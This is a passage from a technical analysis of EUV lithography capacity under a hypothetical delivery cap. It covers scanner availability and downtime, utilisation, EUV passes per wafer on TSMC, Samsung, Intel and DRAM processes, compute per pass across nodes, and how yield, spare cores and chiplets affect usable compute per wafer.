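Early EUV scanners spent much of their time out of service. According to SemiWiki, ASML had achieved 70% availability by 2015 on machines with a 125-watt source. The more powerful NXE:3400B started lower, with 40% availability at the end of March 2018, and reached 70 to 80% by that November, according to *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018).

ASML missed its target of 88% uptime by the end of 2018. In July 2019 the best fifth of the machines were only approaching 85% and the worst fifth were at about 70%, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). Some of the lost time went to upgrades that customers could postpone. *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) reports average uptime of about 75% that December, or 85% for customers who postponed upgrades. By mid-2021 machines ranged from 75 to 95%, according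 to *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a summary of an ASML talk by Chen.

Public figures for the Low-NA fleet are scarce after that. Patel's 90%, from March 2026, is an outside estimate, but it is consistent with ASML's goals for its High-NA machines. Bits&Chips reports that ASML treats 90% as the level customers need for volume production and 93% as a longer-term goal. The Low-NA fleet has had years longer to mature, so its average is probably between 90 and 93%. DUV scanners had reached 95% by 2019.

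### What stopped the machines

The droplet generator was one of the largest causes of downtime. In 2014 it ran for about 100 hours before it needed replacing, and a replacement took 14 hours, so a scanner on that schedule lost 12% of its time to this part. By 2018 the average generator in the field ran for more than 700 hours and ASML had cut the replacement time to 8 hours, which reduced the loss to about 1%. Older machines also had to power down for a tin refill, whereas the NXE:3400C can be refilled while it runs.

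The collector caused longer stops. Tin gradually dims the mirror, and engineers eventually have to swap it. Fomenkov compared three models in 2019:

| Model | Source power | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Time to swap the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 W | 0.6% | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 W | 0.4% | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 W | 0.15% | 28 hours |

For the 3400C, ASML redesigned the source vessel to bring the time for a collector swap below 8 hours. The new vessel has a door for the collector and measuring instruments on the outside, and engineers no longer have to align the laser beam by hand.

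Quick swaps matter for speed as well as availability, because a scanner with a dim collector has to expose each field for longer. By 2021 a collector lost 10% of its reflectivity over 200 billion pulses, or 46 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses per second. Swapping it at that point takes 8 hours, or 0.7% of the scanner's time. The slower exposures before the swap reduce a 3400C's throughput by about 3% at 30 mJ/cm², because the mirror is on average 5% dimmer than a clean one. If the owner had enough spare collectors, swapping every three weeks or so would lower availability slightly but raise output, because the combined loss would fall from 3.8% to 3.0%.

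Long breakdowns are harder to prevent. A scanner with 75% availability is out of service for 91 days a year, compared with 18 days for one with 95%. ASML says it keeps support engineers at customers' sites around the clock, and that about 95% of problems never go beyond the local team. Its engineers also use data from the scanners' sensors to spot failing parts before they break. This support would continue under a delivery cap. ASML's *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists the availability of installed NXE scanners among the main aims of the company's research in 2025.

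### Why better availability can add only a little more

When the 3400B went from 40% to 80% availability, the number of wafers it could expose doubled. A scanner already at 90% has much less room to improve. Reaching 95% would add 438 hours per scanner per year and raise wafer capacity by 5.6% (95 ÷ 90 = 1.056). Across a fleet of 320, that is equivalent to about 18 extra scanners. If the fleet is already at 93%, reaching 95% would add only 2.2%.

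High-NA scanners have more room to improve because they are new. ASML shipped the first one in late 2023, and customers exposed the first wafer almost a year later, according to Malik in *The Future Of EUV*. Fleet availability was 84% in July 2026, and ASML is trying to shorten both planned maintenance and unusually long breakdowns. Reaching its long-term goal of 93% would add 11% to the hours available. High-NA is maturing faster than Low-NA did. The first 0.33 NA machine shipped in early 2013, and Low-NA availability was 70% in 2015, when those scanners were about as old as High-NA scanners were in July 2026. Only ten High-NA scanners are running, however, so the gain would hardly affect world output.

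The High-NA scanners also show that high availability doesn't always mean high output. Customers had exposed between 400,000 and 500,000 High-NA wafers by the end of 2025 and more than 1.35 million by mid-July 2026. If ten scanners were running between those dates, each averaged 430 to 490 wafers a day. The newest model reached 135 wafers per hour in acceptance tests, or 3,240 a day. The fleet was available more than 80% of the time, but on that assumption it exposed only about 15% as many wafers as that rate would allow, most likely because its owners were still using it largely for research and qualification.

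### How unevenly owners used their scanners

Low-NA scanners have shown a similar but smaller gap. In 2018 ASML reported as an achievement that a 3400B had averaged over 1,000 wafers a day for six weeks. By 2021 the one-day record was 2,500. In February 2022 a 3600D passed 3,000 wafers in a day, which is 78% of the 3,840 it would process in 24 hours at its rated 160 wafers per hour. A higher dose than the rating assumes could explain the whole shortfall.

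Few scanners came near that pace for long. Maas and colleagues counted the machines that exposed more than half a million wafers in a calendar year. The table compares their count with the number of scanners, from the 3400B onwards, that ASML had shipped by the start of each year.

| Year | Scanners shipped by start of year | Scanners above 500,000 wafers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
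| 2020 | 53 | 1 | 2% |
| 2021 | 85 | 15 | 18% |
| 2022 | 127 | 51 | 40% |

Half a million wafers a year is 1,370 a day, less than half the daily record. Even so, 60% of the scanners shipped by the start of 2022 probably fell short of half a million a year. Patel's assumptions for 2026 imply an average of 591,300 passes per scanner per year, so if he is right, the typical scanner now does more than most did in 2022.

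Some of the slower machines were new. ASML shipped 12 of the 127 in the last quarter of 2021, and a scanner must be installed and tested before it can print products. Others were used for research. ASML's list of EUV sites includes IBM's research centre in Albany and imec in Leuven, and chipmakers also set scanners aside to develop their next node. Demand for phones and PCs weakened during 2022, which left some fabs with fewer wafers to print.

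The products a fab made mattered most on older machines. At a dose of 60 mJ/cm², a 3400B exposes about 66 wafers per hour, so it would have to run 86% of the time to expose half a million wafers in a year. A 3600D at the same dose would need only 55%. A fab that makes many different chips also changes masks more often, and a scanner sometimes sits idle because its next wafers are still waiting at an etching or deposition machine.

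Installation and weak demand reduce scanner use only temporarily, so a busy fleet with no new machines would have no spare capacity from either. High exposure doses and old machines would still limit output. Owners could recover mainly the hours when working scanners sit idle for lack of wafers.

### How much idle time a cap would start with

An energy-saving programme at TSMC allows a rough estimate of how often its scanners used to sit idle. TSMC worked with suppliers on a mode that cuts a scanner's power draw by 44%, and estimated in a pilot fab that this would save 8% of the machine's energy over a year. If the mode runs only when the scanner is idle, and the machine otherwise draws steady power, the scanner is idle about 18% of the time (8 ÷ 44). The true share would be lower if the mode also runs during maintenance, and higher if it misses short gaps between batches.

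Idle time has probably fallen since then. ASML attributes part of its 2025 growth in service sales to "higher levels of lithography tool use for certain customers". Demand for memory chips had exceeded supply by the end of that year, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reports that customers are expected to want more scanners than ASML can supply in both 2027 and 2028, so the shortage should last. But some idle time will remain wherever a lack of cleanroom space limits the other machines in the fab.

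The next table gives estimates of how the fleet's hours might divide at three levels of demand. The 18% comes from the TSMC calculation. Availability is 90% in the first two columns and 93% in the third. The other figures are assumptions.

| State | Before the shortage | Start of a cap | Fleet run as hard as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 67% | 79% | 87% |
| Standby | 18% | 7% | 3% |
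| Engineering | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Planned maintenance | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Breakdown | 5% | 5% | 3% |

Owners could raise production hours by about 10% at the start of a cap, compared with 30% before the shortage. The 10% estimate depends heavily on how much standby time is left. The gain would be 5% if standby had already fallen to 3% of all hours, and 18% if it were still 12%. Part of this reserve may overlap with the waiting time in Patel's 75 wafers per hour, so adding the two could count some time twice.

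Fabs keep some idle time on purpose, because wafers queue for longer as a scanner gets busier. In the simplest queueing model, with one machine and random arrivals,

average wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is utilization. A batch of 25 wafers takes 20 minutes at 75 wafers per hour. It would wait 80 minutes on average at 80% utilization and 380 minutes at 95%. Over 20 EUV passes, the difference adds up to about four days. Breakdowns and uneven arrivals would make the real delay longer, but a chip can take six months to make anyway. A chipmaker that can't buy another scanner would probably accept the wait in return for 19% more wafers.

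Engineering time is harder to give up because fabs need it to qualify new products and to test the lower doses and faster resists that would speed up the same scanners. Chipmakers could move whole machines from research to production, which would raise output quickly but delay their next node.

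## EUV layers per wafer and the choice of node

Even if its EUV scanners can't perform more passes in total, a chipmaker can produce more wafers by using fewer passes on each one. Cutting passes per wafer from 20 to 19 raises wafer output by 5.3% (20 ÷ 19), about as much as raising scanner availability from 90% to 95%. A chipmaker can cut passes by changing how it prints some layers or by moving production to a node that uses less EUV.

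### How many passes each process takes

TSMC doesn't publish full EUV layer counts, so most figures come from analysts and the press. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* gives up to four EUV layers for N7+, a 7 nm process, and up to 14 for N5. It also quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who put N5 at over 10 layers and N3 at over 20.

TSMC developed two main versions of its 3 nm process, the original N3B and the simpler N3E. *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) estimates that N3B uses 25 EUV layers and N3E uses 19, and WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives the same estimates. The only available figure for N2 is an unofficial 20 to 22 layers, from Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math*. This is consistent with WikiChip Fuse's expectation that the count would rise only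 modestly. Samsung's counts come from a Korean press report summarized in TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024).

| Process | EUV passes per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7+ | up to 4 | Press report |
| TSMC N5 | up to 14 | Press report; ASML's chief executive said "over 10" |
| TSMC N3B | about 25 | Analysts' estimate; ASML's chief executive said "over 20" for N3 |
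| TSMC N3E | about 19 | Analysts' estimate |
| TSMC N2 | 20–22 | Unofficial estimate, weakly sourced |
| Samsung 3 nm | 20 | Press report |
| Samsung 2 nm | high 20s | Press report |
| Intel 18A | no total published | – |

Analysts' figures for EUV "layers" are usually estimates of exposures, so a layer that takes two exposures counts twice. Patel and Ahmad report that TSMC's N4 is a refinement of N5 that uses fewer masks, but they don't say whether any of the dropped masks are EUV masks. KitGuru reports that Intel 18A uses EUV on its five lowest metal layers, M0 to M4. Other layers probably use it as well.

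### How N3E saves six passes

N3B packs its finest wires closer together than one EUV exposure can reliably print. Patel, Cozma and Ahmad (2023), in *EUV Requirements Halved?*, put the practical limit of a single exposure at a pitch of about 32 nm. A fab prints finer pitches by splitting the pattern between two masks and running the wafer through the scanner twice.

For N3E, TSMC spaced some features further apart so that one exposure would be enough. Patel and Ahmad name six layers that changed: the contacts, two layers of vias (the vertical links between wires) and the metal layers M0, M1 and M2. Removing one exposure from each accounts for the drop from 25 exposures to 19. TSMC mentioned only three critical layers. WikiChip Fuse assumes that each of the three includes both lines and vias, which also gives six fewer exposures. If TSMC meant only three fewer exposures, N3E would need 22.

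N3E probably still prints at least one layer twice. Its finest wires have a pitch of 23 nm, and a Low-NA scanner that resolves 13 nm features can't print a pitch below 26 nm in one exposure. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) reports that N3E needs no double patterning, but *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node* (Byrne) reports that it has fewer double-patterned layers than N3B, which is more consistent with the 23 nm pitch. The count of 19 could therefore be off by a few passes, although it is close to Patel's figure of 20 for 3 nm wafers in 2026.

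N3E is only slightly less dense than N3B. TSMC rates logic density at 1.7 times that of N5 for N3B and 1.6 times for N3E, a loss of 6%. A cell of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, grew from 0.0199 to 0.021 square micrometres, or about 5.5%. N3E needs 24% fewer EUV passes, so each pass prints about 24% more logic transistors than a pass on N3B. N3E also has better yields and uses slightly less power.

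### Wider spacing, single exposures and pattern shaping

On 18A, Intel also made room to space signal wires further apart by moving the power wires, which normally share the front of the chip, to the back. With this design, called backside power delivery, EUV can print the signal wires directly. A technology brief from Intel (2026) reports up to 44% fewer masks and up to 42% fewer process steps at two of the lowest signal layers. The total EUV saving is smaller than these percentages, because they cover only two layers and some of the masks removed may have been for DUV.

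Backside power adds metal layers to the back of the chip, three of them according to KitGuru. These wires are coarse enough to make with older equipment, so they shouldn't offset the EUV savings. Its effect on density is harder to judge. Intel credits backside power with shrinking blocks of circuits by 6 to 11%, but Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, ranks Intel's 18A well behind TSMC's N2 in logic density. Adding backside power to an existing design also requires redoing much of the layout.

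A fab with a better resist or mask can sometimes replace two exposures with one at the same pitch. The single exposure usually needs a higher dose, which offsets part of the time saved. On a 3800E with 8 seconds of overhead per exposure, two exposures at 60 mJ/cm² take 49 seconds per wafer, and one at 90 mJ/cm² takes 33. The single exposure saves scanner time as long as its dose stays below about 150 mJ/cm².

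Defects set a tighter limit. In ASML's data for single exposures, defects rose exponentially once the gap between the ends of two lines fell below 27 nm. Patel and colleagues think this rise would begin at 30 nm or above in real chips, which have more complicated wiring.

Pattern shaping brings the ends of lines closer together without a second exposure. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, sells a machine for it called Sculpta. The fab first prints the lines with a wide gap between their ends. Sculpta then directs an angled ribbon of plasma at the wafer, which lengthens the features in one direction and narrows the gap. According to Applied, a feature grows 20 times as much in the chosen direction as in the other.

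Applied estimates that one extra EUV exposure, with the etching that follows it, costs about $350 million in equipment for every 100,000 wafers a month, plus $70 per wafer. It claims that Sculpta saves $250 million of the equipment cost and $50 of the cost per wafer, so the shaping step would cost roughly $100 million and $20 per wafer. Using Patel's figures for throughput and availability, removing one exposure from 100,000 wafers a month also frees two EUV scanners.

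Shaping changes the size of features but not their pitch, so it can't fit more wires into the same space. It therefore replaces a second exposure only where that exposure would have trimmed lines or enlarged holes. Patel and colleagues expected 2 nm-class nodes to have more than ten EUV multi-patterning steps without shaping, but rejected the idea that it could replace the extra exposure everywhere.

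### High-NA scanners already in fabs

High-NA scanners save the most passes on the finest layers. Patel and Koch describe an Intel test in which one High-NA exposure replaced three Low-NA exposures and a sequence of more than 40 process steps. IBM estimated that a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a Low-NA one, so a chipmaker that could freely buy both machines would use High-NA only where it replaced at least three exposures. A chipmaker that owned a High-NA scanner but couldn't buy more scanners would also use it to replace two, since the machine is already paid for and Low-NA passes are scarce.

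High-NA's exposure field is half the usual size, so a large AI processor has to be designed around the smaller field or stitched together from two exposures. Intel offers tools for stitching, but Patel and Koch doubted in 2025 that all chip designers would accept it. IBM also found that a single High-NA exposure may leave the gaps between line ends too wide, which would require pattern shaping as well.

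Intel uses High-NA scanners in volume production to print selected 18A layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel qualified these layers on both High-NA and Low-NA scanners, with matching yields. This shows that High-NA scanners can make products, but using them on 18A may save few passes, because Intel designed the node so that Low-NA scanners could print much of its wiring directly.

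Ten High-NA scanners could do the work of 30 Low-NA scanners, or about 9% of a fleet of 320, if they ran at the same hourly rate and each High-NA pass replaced three Low-NA passes. At the pace their owners ran them in early 2026, the ten could replace at most about nine Low-NA scanners.

Few current products could use the full capacity. Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* reports that ASML expects advanced logic to have four to six High-NA layers by 2030, and DRAM two or three. At Patel's figures for throughput and availability, ten scanners could print five layers on about 100,000 wafers a month. But ASML says TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA in volume until 2030. A delivery cap that began before then would leave TSMC with few or no High-NA machines.

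### Memory's growing share, and DUV as a substitute

Memory makers have adopted EUV at very different speeds. Recent DRAM generations are called 1a, 1b and 1c, and Micron's 1γ corresponds to 1c. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers* reports that SK hynix went from one EUV layer to five or more. Lee (2025), in *The number of EUV layers will be reduced by 30%*, reports that Samsung cut the number of EUV layers planned for 1c to improve yields. Micron uses EUV for a single layer of 1γ, according to TrendForce's *Micron Pioneers 1γ DDR5 Samples with Reduced EUV Use* (2025).

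| DRAM | EUV passes per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix 1a | 1 | Press report |
| SK hynix 1b | 4 | Press report |
| SK hynix 1c | 5 or more | Press report |
| Samsung 1c | 6–7 (earlier plan: 8–9) | Press report |
| Micron 1γ | 1 | Press report |
| Industry, 2025 | 5 | ASML's forecast |
| Industry, 2030 | 7–10 | ASML's forecast |

The average is rising because newer generations are replacing older ones. TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026) forecasts that 1c will grow from 13% of SK hynix's DRAM output in the second quarter of 2026 to 34% in the fourth. If the rest were 1b, the company's average would rise from 4.1 to 4.3 passes per wafer. If ASML's forecast for 2030 holds, and a gigawatt still needs as many wafers as in Patel's estimate, DRAM's share of the passes would grow from about 40% to between 50% and 59%.

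Micron's process suggests that much of this growth is a choice. Micron prints most of its critical layers with immersion DUV, the sharpest kind of DUV lithography, and splits the finest ones over several exposures. If all DRAM needed only one EUV pass, as Micron's does, a gigawatt would take 1.36 million passes instead of 2 million. The same fleet could then support up to 47% more compute, a larger gain than any of the changes to logic described above.

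Getting all of that gain would be hard. An industry source quoted by TrendForce expects DUV to fall further behind once a design has more than three layers that would otherwise use EUV. The extra DUV steps can lower yields, and they take up scarce cleanroom space. Micron itself plans to use more EUV in its next generation, 1δ, partly to save floor space. ASML reports that DRAM makers are moving from multi-patterning to single EUV exposures because these cost less.

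Replacing only two EUV layers would be more realistic. It would save 340,000 passes per gigawatt, or 17%, and let the fleet support about 20% more compute. If each of those layers took three or four DUV exposures, the memory makers would need 1.0 to 1.4 million extra exposures. One immersion scanner could handle them within a year if it averaged 200 wafers an hour and ran 90% of the time. A cap on EUV deliveries would not stop a memory maker from buying an immersion scanner, and ASML expected to ship about 130 of them in 2026.

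The companies that own the machines would benefit first from the savings. SK hynix could use the freed passes to make more DRAM, but TSMC would benefit only if SK hynix sold it some scanners. Such a sale would make sense if logic became a tighter limit than DRAM.

### Compute per pass

Dividing a wafer's output by the passes it needs gives a way to compare nodes:

compute per pass = compute per wafer ÷ EUV passes per wafer

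Suppose one node takes 14 EUV passes per wafer and another takes 20. The second must deliver at least 1.43 times as much compute per wafer (20 ÷ 14) to match the first node's compute output from the same scanners. If it delivers only 1.3 times as much, moving production there lowers the fleet's compute output by 9%.

The next table applies this to TSMC's nodes, with N5 set to 1. It assumes that the same design runs at the same clock speed on every node, so compute per wafer rises in proportion to transistor density. Patel and Ahmad estimate that N3E is 1.3 times as dense as N5 for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. N3P is a slightly shrunken version of N3E that is 4% denser and should need the same number of passes. TSMC says N2 is at least 15% denser than N3E.

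| Node | Passes | Compute per wafer | Compute per pass | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| N4P | up to 14 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| N3E | 19 | 1.30 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| N3P | 19 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.61–0.65 |
| N2 | 20–22 | 1.50 | 0.95–1.05 | 0.48 |

From N5 to N2, the number of EUV passes has grown about as fast as density, so compute per pass has hardly changed. The differences between the nodes are smaller than the uncertainty in the pass counts. For example, if N5 took 12 passes, its compute per pass would be 17% higher, which would put it above all the 3 nm and 2 nm versions. Energy use, though, has fallen by about half.

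Designers can turn that efficiency into speed. At the same power for the same circuit, TSMC rates N3E as 18% faster than N5, and N2 as 15% faster than N3E. At those speeds, compute per pass rises to 1.13 for N3E and to between 1.29 and 1.42 for N2. But because more transistors share each square millimetre, an N3E chip would give off 30% more heat per unit of area than an N5 chip, and an N2 chip 50% more.

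The choice of node also depends on the type of circuit. Pure logic is 1.6 times as dense on N3E as on N5, which gives 1.18 times the compute per pass even at the same speed. SRAM cells are the same size on both nodes, so the same amount of SRAM takes 36% more passes on N3E. If everything except logic stayed the same size, logic would have to fill about 70% of a chip's area on N5 for the two nodes to give equal compute per pass. A chipmaker could also put logic and SRAM on separate dies, with the logic on N3E and the SRAM on N5.

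### What older nodes cost in electricity

At equal speed, N4P gives the most compute per pass of any node in the table, about 6% more than N3P. The advantage is smaller once memory is included, because logic at 3 nm accounts for 55% of the passes in Patel's estimate. Making those chips on N4P would therefore save only about 3% of the total. The chips would also use about 24% more energy for the same work. If they draw half of a data centre's power, its electricity use would rise by 12%.

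A company with plenty of power might accept less efficient chips to get 3% more compute from the same scanners. For one gigawatt, the extra 120 megawatts would cost about $53 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour, before the cost of generators and cooling. The extra compute would be worth about $1.5 billion, at Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. If the site had no spare power, the less efficient chips would reduce the compute it could run.

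The saving would be much larger on TSMC's original 7 nm process, which uses no EUV. A gigawatt's worth of today's compute would then need about 0.9 million EUV passes, nearly all for memory, and the same fleet could support more than twice as much compute. TSMC rated N5's logic density at 1.84 times that of N7, and Patel and Ahmad cite a measured figure of about 1.52. Replacing 55,000 wafers of N3P would therefore take 113,000 to 137,000 wafers at 7 nm. The 7 nm chips would use about 2.3 times as much energy, which would raise the data centre's electricity use by about 60% if chips account for half of it.

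Patel's interviewer asked him in March 2026 whether an EUV shortage could bring back 7 nm, and guessed that 7 nm capacity might match the roughly 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm. At that rate, 7 nm fabs making nothing else could supply as much compute each year as 13 to 16 gigawatts of Rubin systems. The whole EUV fleet of about 320 scanners could supply about 91 gigawatts, at 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, if it were used only for AI.

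Patel thought a return to 7 nm was possible if compute became valuable enough, but unlikely on a large scale. His main objection was that chips made on newer nodes outperform 7 nm chips by more than the difference in density suggests. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip but only about one terabyte per second between chips. Spreading the same work over more, weaker chips therefore slows it down. He said Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation before Rubin, runs some models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper, a much larger gap than the difference in their raw computing speeds.

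That example supports only part of his argument. Hopper and Blackwell use the same class of process, so the gap comes from better chip design and networking. Designers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip. Patel agreed that some would carry over but said others would not fit.

### Which node a chipmaker short of passes would choose

A chipmaker with modern scanners and limited electricity would do best with N3P or N2. Both give about as much compute per EUV pass as N5 and use far less energy. The choice between them depends on how many passes N2 takes, which TSMC has not published. At 20 passes, N2 would give 9% more compute per pass than N3E, and at 22 it would give about the same. At 28, in line with Samsung's count for its own 2 nm process, it would give 22% less, and only a higher clock speed could make up the difference.

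The same test applies to TSMC's following node, A14, which is planned for production in 2028. TSMC (2025) promises that A14's logic density will be more than 20% higher than N2's. If N2 takes 22 EUV passes and both nodes run at the same speed, A14 could take up to 26 passes without providing less compute per pass than N2. Smaller steps within a generation are less likely to lower compute per pass, because they need few or no new exposures. TSMC (2026) says that N2U will be 2 to 3% denser than N2P, and that A13 will take up 6% less area than A14.

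However, owners can't move every scanner to the best node. Older models align layers less precisely, so a 3400B that prints N5 wafers may not be accurate enough for N2. ASML reported in July 2026 that chipmakers were still adding capacity at 5 nm and 4 nm alongside 3 nm, because AI systems need many kinds of chips. Under a cap, N5 and N4 fabs would probably keep running to meet that need, and because their scanners would have no better use.

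Older nodes become the better choice for AI processors when electricity is plentiful and EUV passes are the only tight limit on output. Of these nodes, 7 nm offers the largest gain, if chipmakers can find cleanroom space for at least twice as many logic wafers.

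## Yield, chiplets and usable compute per wafer

The AI compute a wafer provides depends on how many of its dies work and how fast each one calculates. A faulty die takes as much EUV scanner time as a good one, so a fab that scraps fewer dies gets more working dies from the same scanners.

### Yield and defect density

Die yield, the share of dies that pass testing, depends mainly on the area of the die and on the defect density, the average number of harmful defects per square centimetre. The simplest formula, the Poisson model, assumes that defects land at random and that one is enough to ruin a die:

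yield = e^(−area × defect density)

At 0.1 defects per cm², an 8 cm² die, close to the largest a scanner can print, has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of 45%. A 4 cm² die has a yield of 67%. Halving the die size therefore gives a fab about 1.5 times as much working silicon from the same wafer (67 ÷ 45).

Real defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several and more dies have none. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) uses a formula that allows for this:

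yield = (1 + area × defect density ÷ α)^(−α)

A lower α means stronger clustering. With the paper's value of 10 for a 7 nm process, the two yields become 46% and 68%, so clustering this mild has little effect on yield.

### Processors with spare cores

Both formulas are too pessimistic for AI processors, which contain many identical cores. Designers include more cores than they promise customers, and the manufacturer switches off the faulty ones. The table shows how many cores each die has and how many are active. The first and last rows come from Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), and the others come from Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement*.

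| Processor | Cores on each die | Active cores | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 144 | 132 | 92% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 80 | 74 | 93% |
| AMD MI300X | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| AMD MI355X | 36 | 32 | 89% |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 970,000 | 900,000 | 93% |

Spare cores protect only part of the die. Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and the connections between cores take up as much as half the die, although designers can also build spares into some of those parts. An H100-sized die has less than one defect on average and can lose 12 cores, so it almost never runs out of spares. To a good approximation, only defects in the unprotected area reduce the yield. The next table applies the Poisson formula to that area alone, at 0.1 defects per cm².

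| Share of the die that can tolerate a defect | Yield at 8 cm² | Yield at 4 cm² | Gain from smaller dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 67% | 49% |
| Half | 67% | 82% | 22% |
| 80% | 85% | 92% | 8% |

Redundancy thus removes more than half of the advantage of smaller dies. An H100 leaves 8% of its cores idle even when they all work, but the higher yield more than makes up for the lost computing power. With half the die protected, each 8 cm² site on the wafer supplies an average of 88 active cores (67% of 132), compared with 65 (45% of 144) without spares.

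A chipmaker short of EUV passes could recover some of the idle cores by selling each die with every working core enabled. The gain would be at most 9% for the H100 (144 ÷ 132) and 5% for the MI300X, and buyers would have to divide their work among chips with different numbers of cores. Even division matters to AMD, which chose 32 cores per die for the MI355X partly to keep the number a power of two.

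Cerebras takes redundancy furthest. Its processor is a single 462 cm² square cut from a whole wafer. Each core covers about 0.05 mm², so a defect disables about a hundredth of the area it would on an H100. But the square covers only 65% of the round wafer, and 93% of its cores are active, so about 61% of the wafer's area is used. The equivalent figure for the H100 is 51 to 65%, based on Cerebras's count of 72 H100-sized dies per wafer, which is probably a little high. Cutting out one giant chip therefore has no clear advantage in silicon used per EUV pass.

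### Defect densities at 7 nm to 2 nm

TSMC has published few absolute defect densities, and none for its 3 nm or 2 nm processes.

| Node | Defect density | Date |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | 0.09 per cm², three quarters into volume production | 2019 |
| N5 | About 1.27 per cm², calculated from an early test chip | December 2019 |
| N5 | 0.10–0.11 per cm², early in volume production | August 2020 |
| N3E | About the same as N5 at the same age | May 2024 |
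| N2 | Below N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage | April 2025 |

The figures for N7 and for N5 in production come from Cutress (2020), *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* calculated the test chip's defect density. The Poisson yield of a 1 cm² N5 die rose from 28% at the test chip stage to 90% in production. In 2021, AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update* reported that N5 yields had since passed the best of the 7 nm family, which suggests fewer than 0.09 defects per cm².

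TSMC's comparison of N3E with N5, reported by Shilov (2024) in *TSMC*, implies that N3E had about 0.1 defects per cm² within its first year of volume production. *CATCH* (2025), a model of chiplet costs, assumes 0.5 defects per cm² for a 3 nm process, which fits a young process better than N3E in 2026. The original N3 was hard to produce with good yields, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs*.

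The evidence on N2 is less precise. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* describes a TSMC chart that compares nodes at the same stage but gives no absolute values. Press reports in December 2024 put N2's trial yield above 60%. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%* reports that Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, objected that a percentage means nothing without the die size. He was right, because a 60% yield implies 0.51 defects per cm² on a 1 cm² die without spares, but only 0.06 on an 8 cm² die. New Kerala's *TSMC Unveils 2nm Roadmap and Advanced Packaging Breakthroughs at Symposium* includes a report that Samsung's 2 nm yield is in the mid-50s, also without a die size. TSMC started volume production of N2 in late 2025 and in April 2026 described its yield as strong.

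### How much a mature node can still gain

Most of the improvement in yield comes early in a node's life. For an 8 cm² die that can tolerate defects in half its area, cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm² raises the yield from 14% to 67%, so the same EUV passes produce five times as many good dies. A further cut from 0.10 to 0.08 per cm² adds only 8% more good dies, or 3% if the die can tolerate defects in 80% of its area.

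N5 and N3 have been in volume production for years, so gains of 3 to 8% are more realistic than another halving of defects, which would add 8 to 22%. N2 probably has more room to improve because it is younger. A cap on EUV deliveries wouldn't stop defect densities from falling. TSMC attributes the decline mainly to production volume and to the variety of products on a node, and both would continue with the existing machines.

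Layout changes can also put more dies on each wafer of an old node. TSMC (2024) announced N4C, a version of N4P with smaller building blocks, and promised up to 8.5% lower cost per die. If all of the saving came from fitting more good dies on a wafer, output would rise by up to 9%. But TSMC also credits N4C with a simpler process, so some of the saving probably comes from cheaper wafers.

### Moving cache and input/output to older nodes

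Designers can divide a processor into chiplets, smaller dies that work together in one package, and make them on different nodes. The best candidates for an older node are cache and the input/output (I/O) circuits that carry signals to memory and other chips. They shrink little from one node to the next, so printing them on the newest one uses extra EUV passes for little benefit.

AMD's MI300X shows how much splitting a processor between two processes can reduce EUV use. It has eight compute dies on N5 and four I/O dies on N6, an improved 7 nm process. The compute dies sit on top of the I/O dies, which hold 256 megabytes of cache and the connections to HBM. *AMD MI300* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023) estimates that each compute die is about 115 mm² and each I/O die about 370 mm². N6 uses up to five EUV layers and N5 up to 14, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*.

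The number of EUV passes behind each package is

passes per package = sum over all dies of (passes per wafer ÷ good dies per wafer)

About 550 compute dies fit on a wafer, so eight of them take 0.20 passes (8 × 14 ÷ 550) before yield losses. About 155 I/O dies fit, so four take 0.13 passes (4 × 5 ÷ 155). The table compares this design with two imaginary versions made entirely on N5. It assumes that the I/O dies would be 20% smaller on N5, that every node has 0.1 defects per cm², and that half of each die can tolerate a defect.

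| Version | Dies | Passes before yield losses | Passes after yield losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large dies, all N5 | 3 × 700 mm² | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Chiplets, all N5 | 8 × 115 mm² and 4 × 296 mm² | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Actual MI300X, N5 and N6 | 8 × 115 mm² and 4 × 370 mm² | 0.33 | 0.37 |

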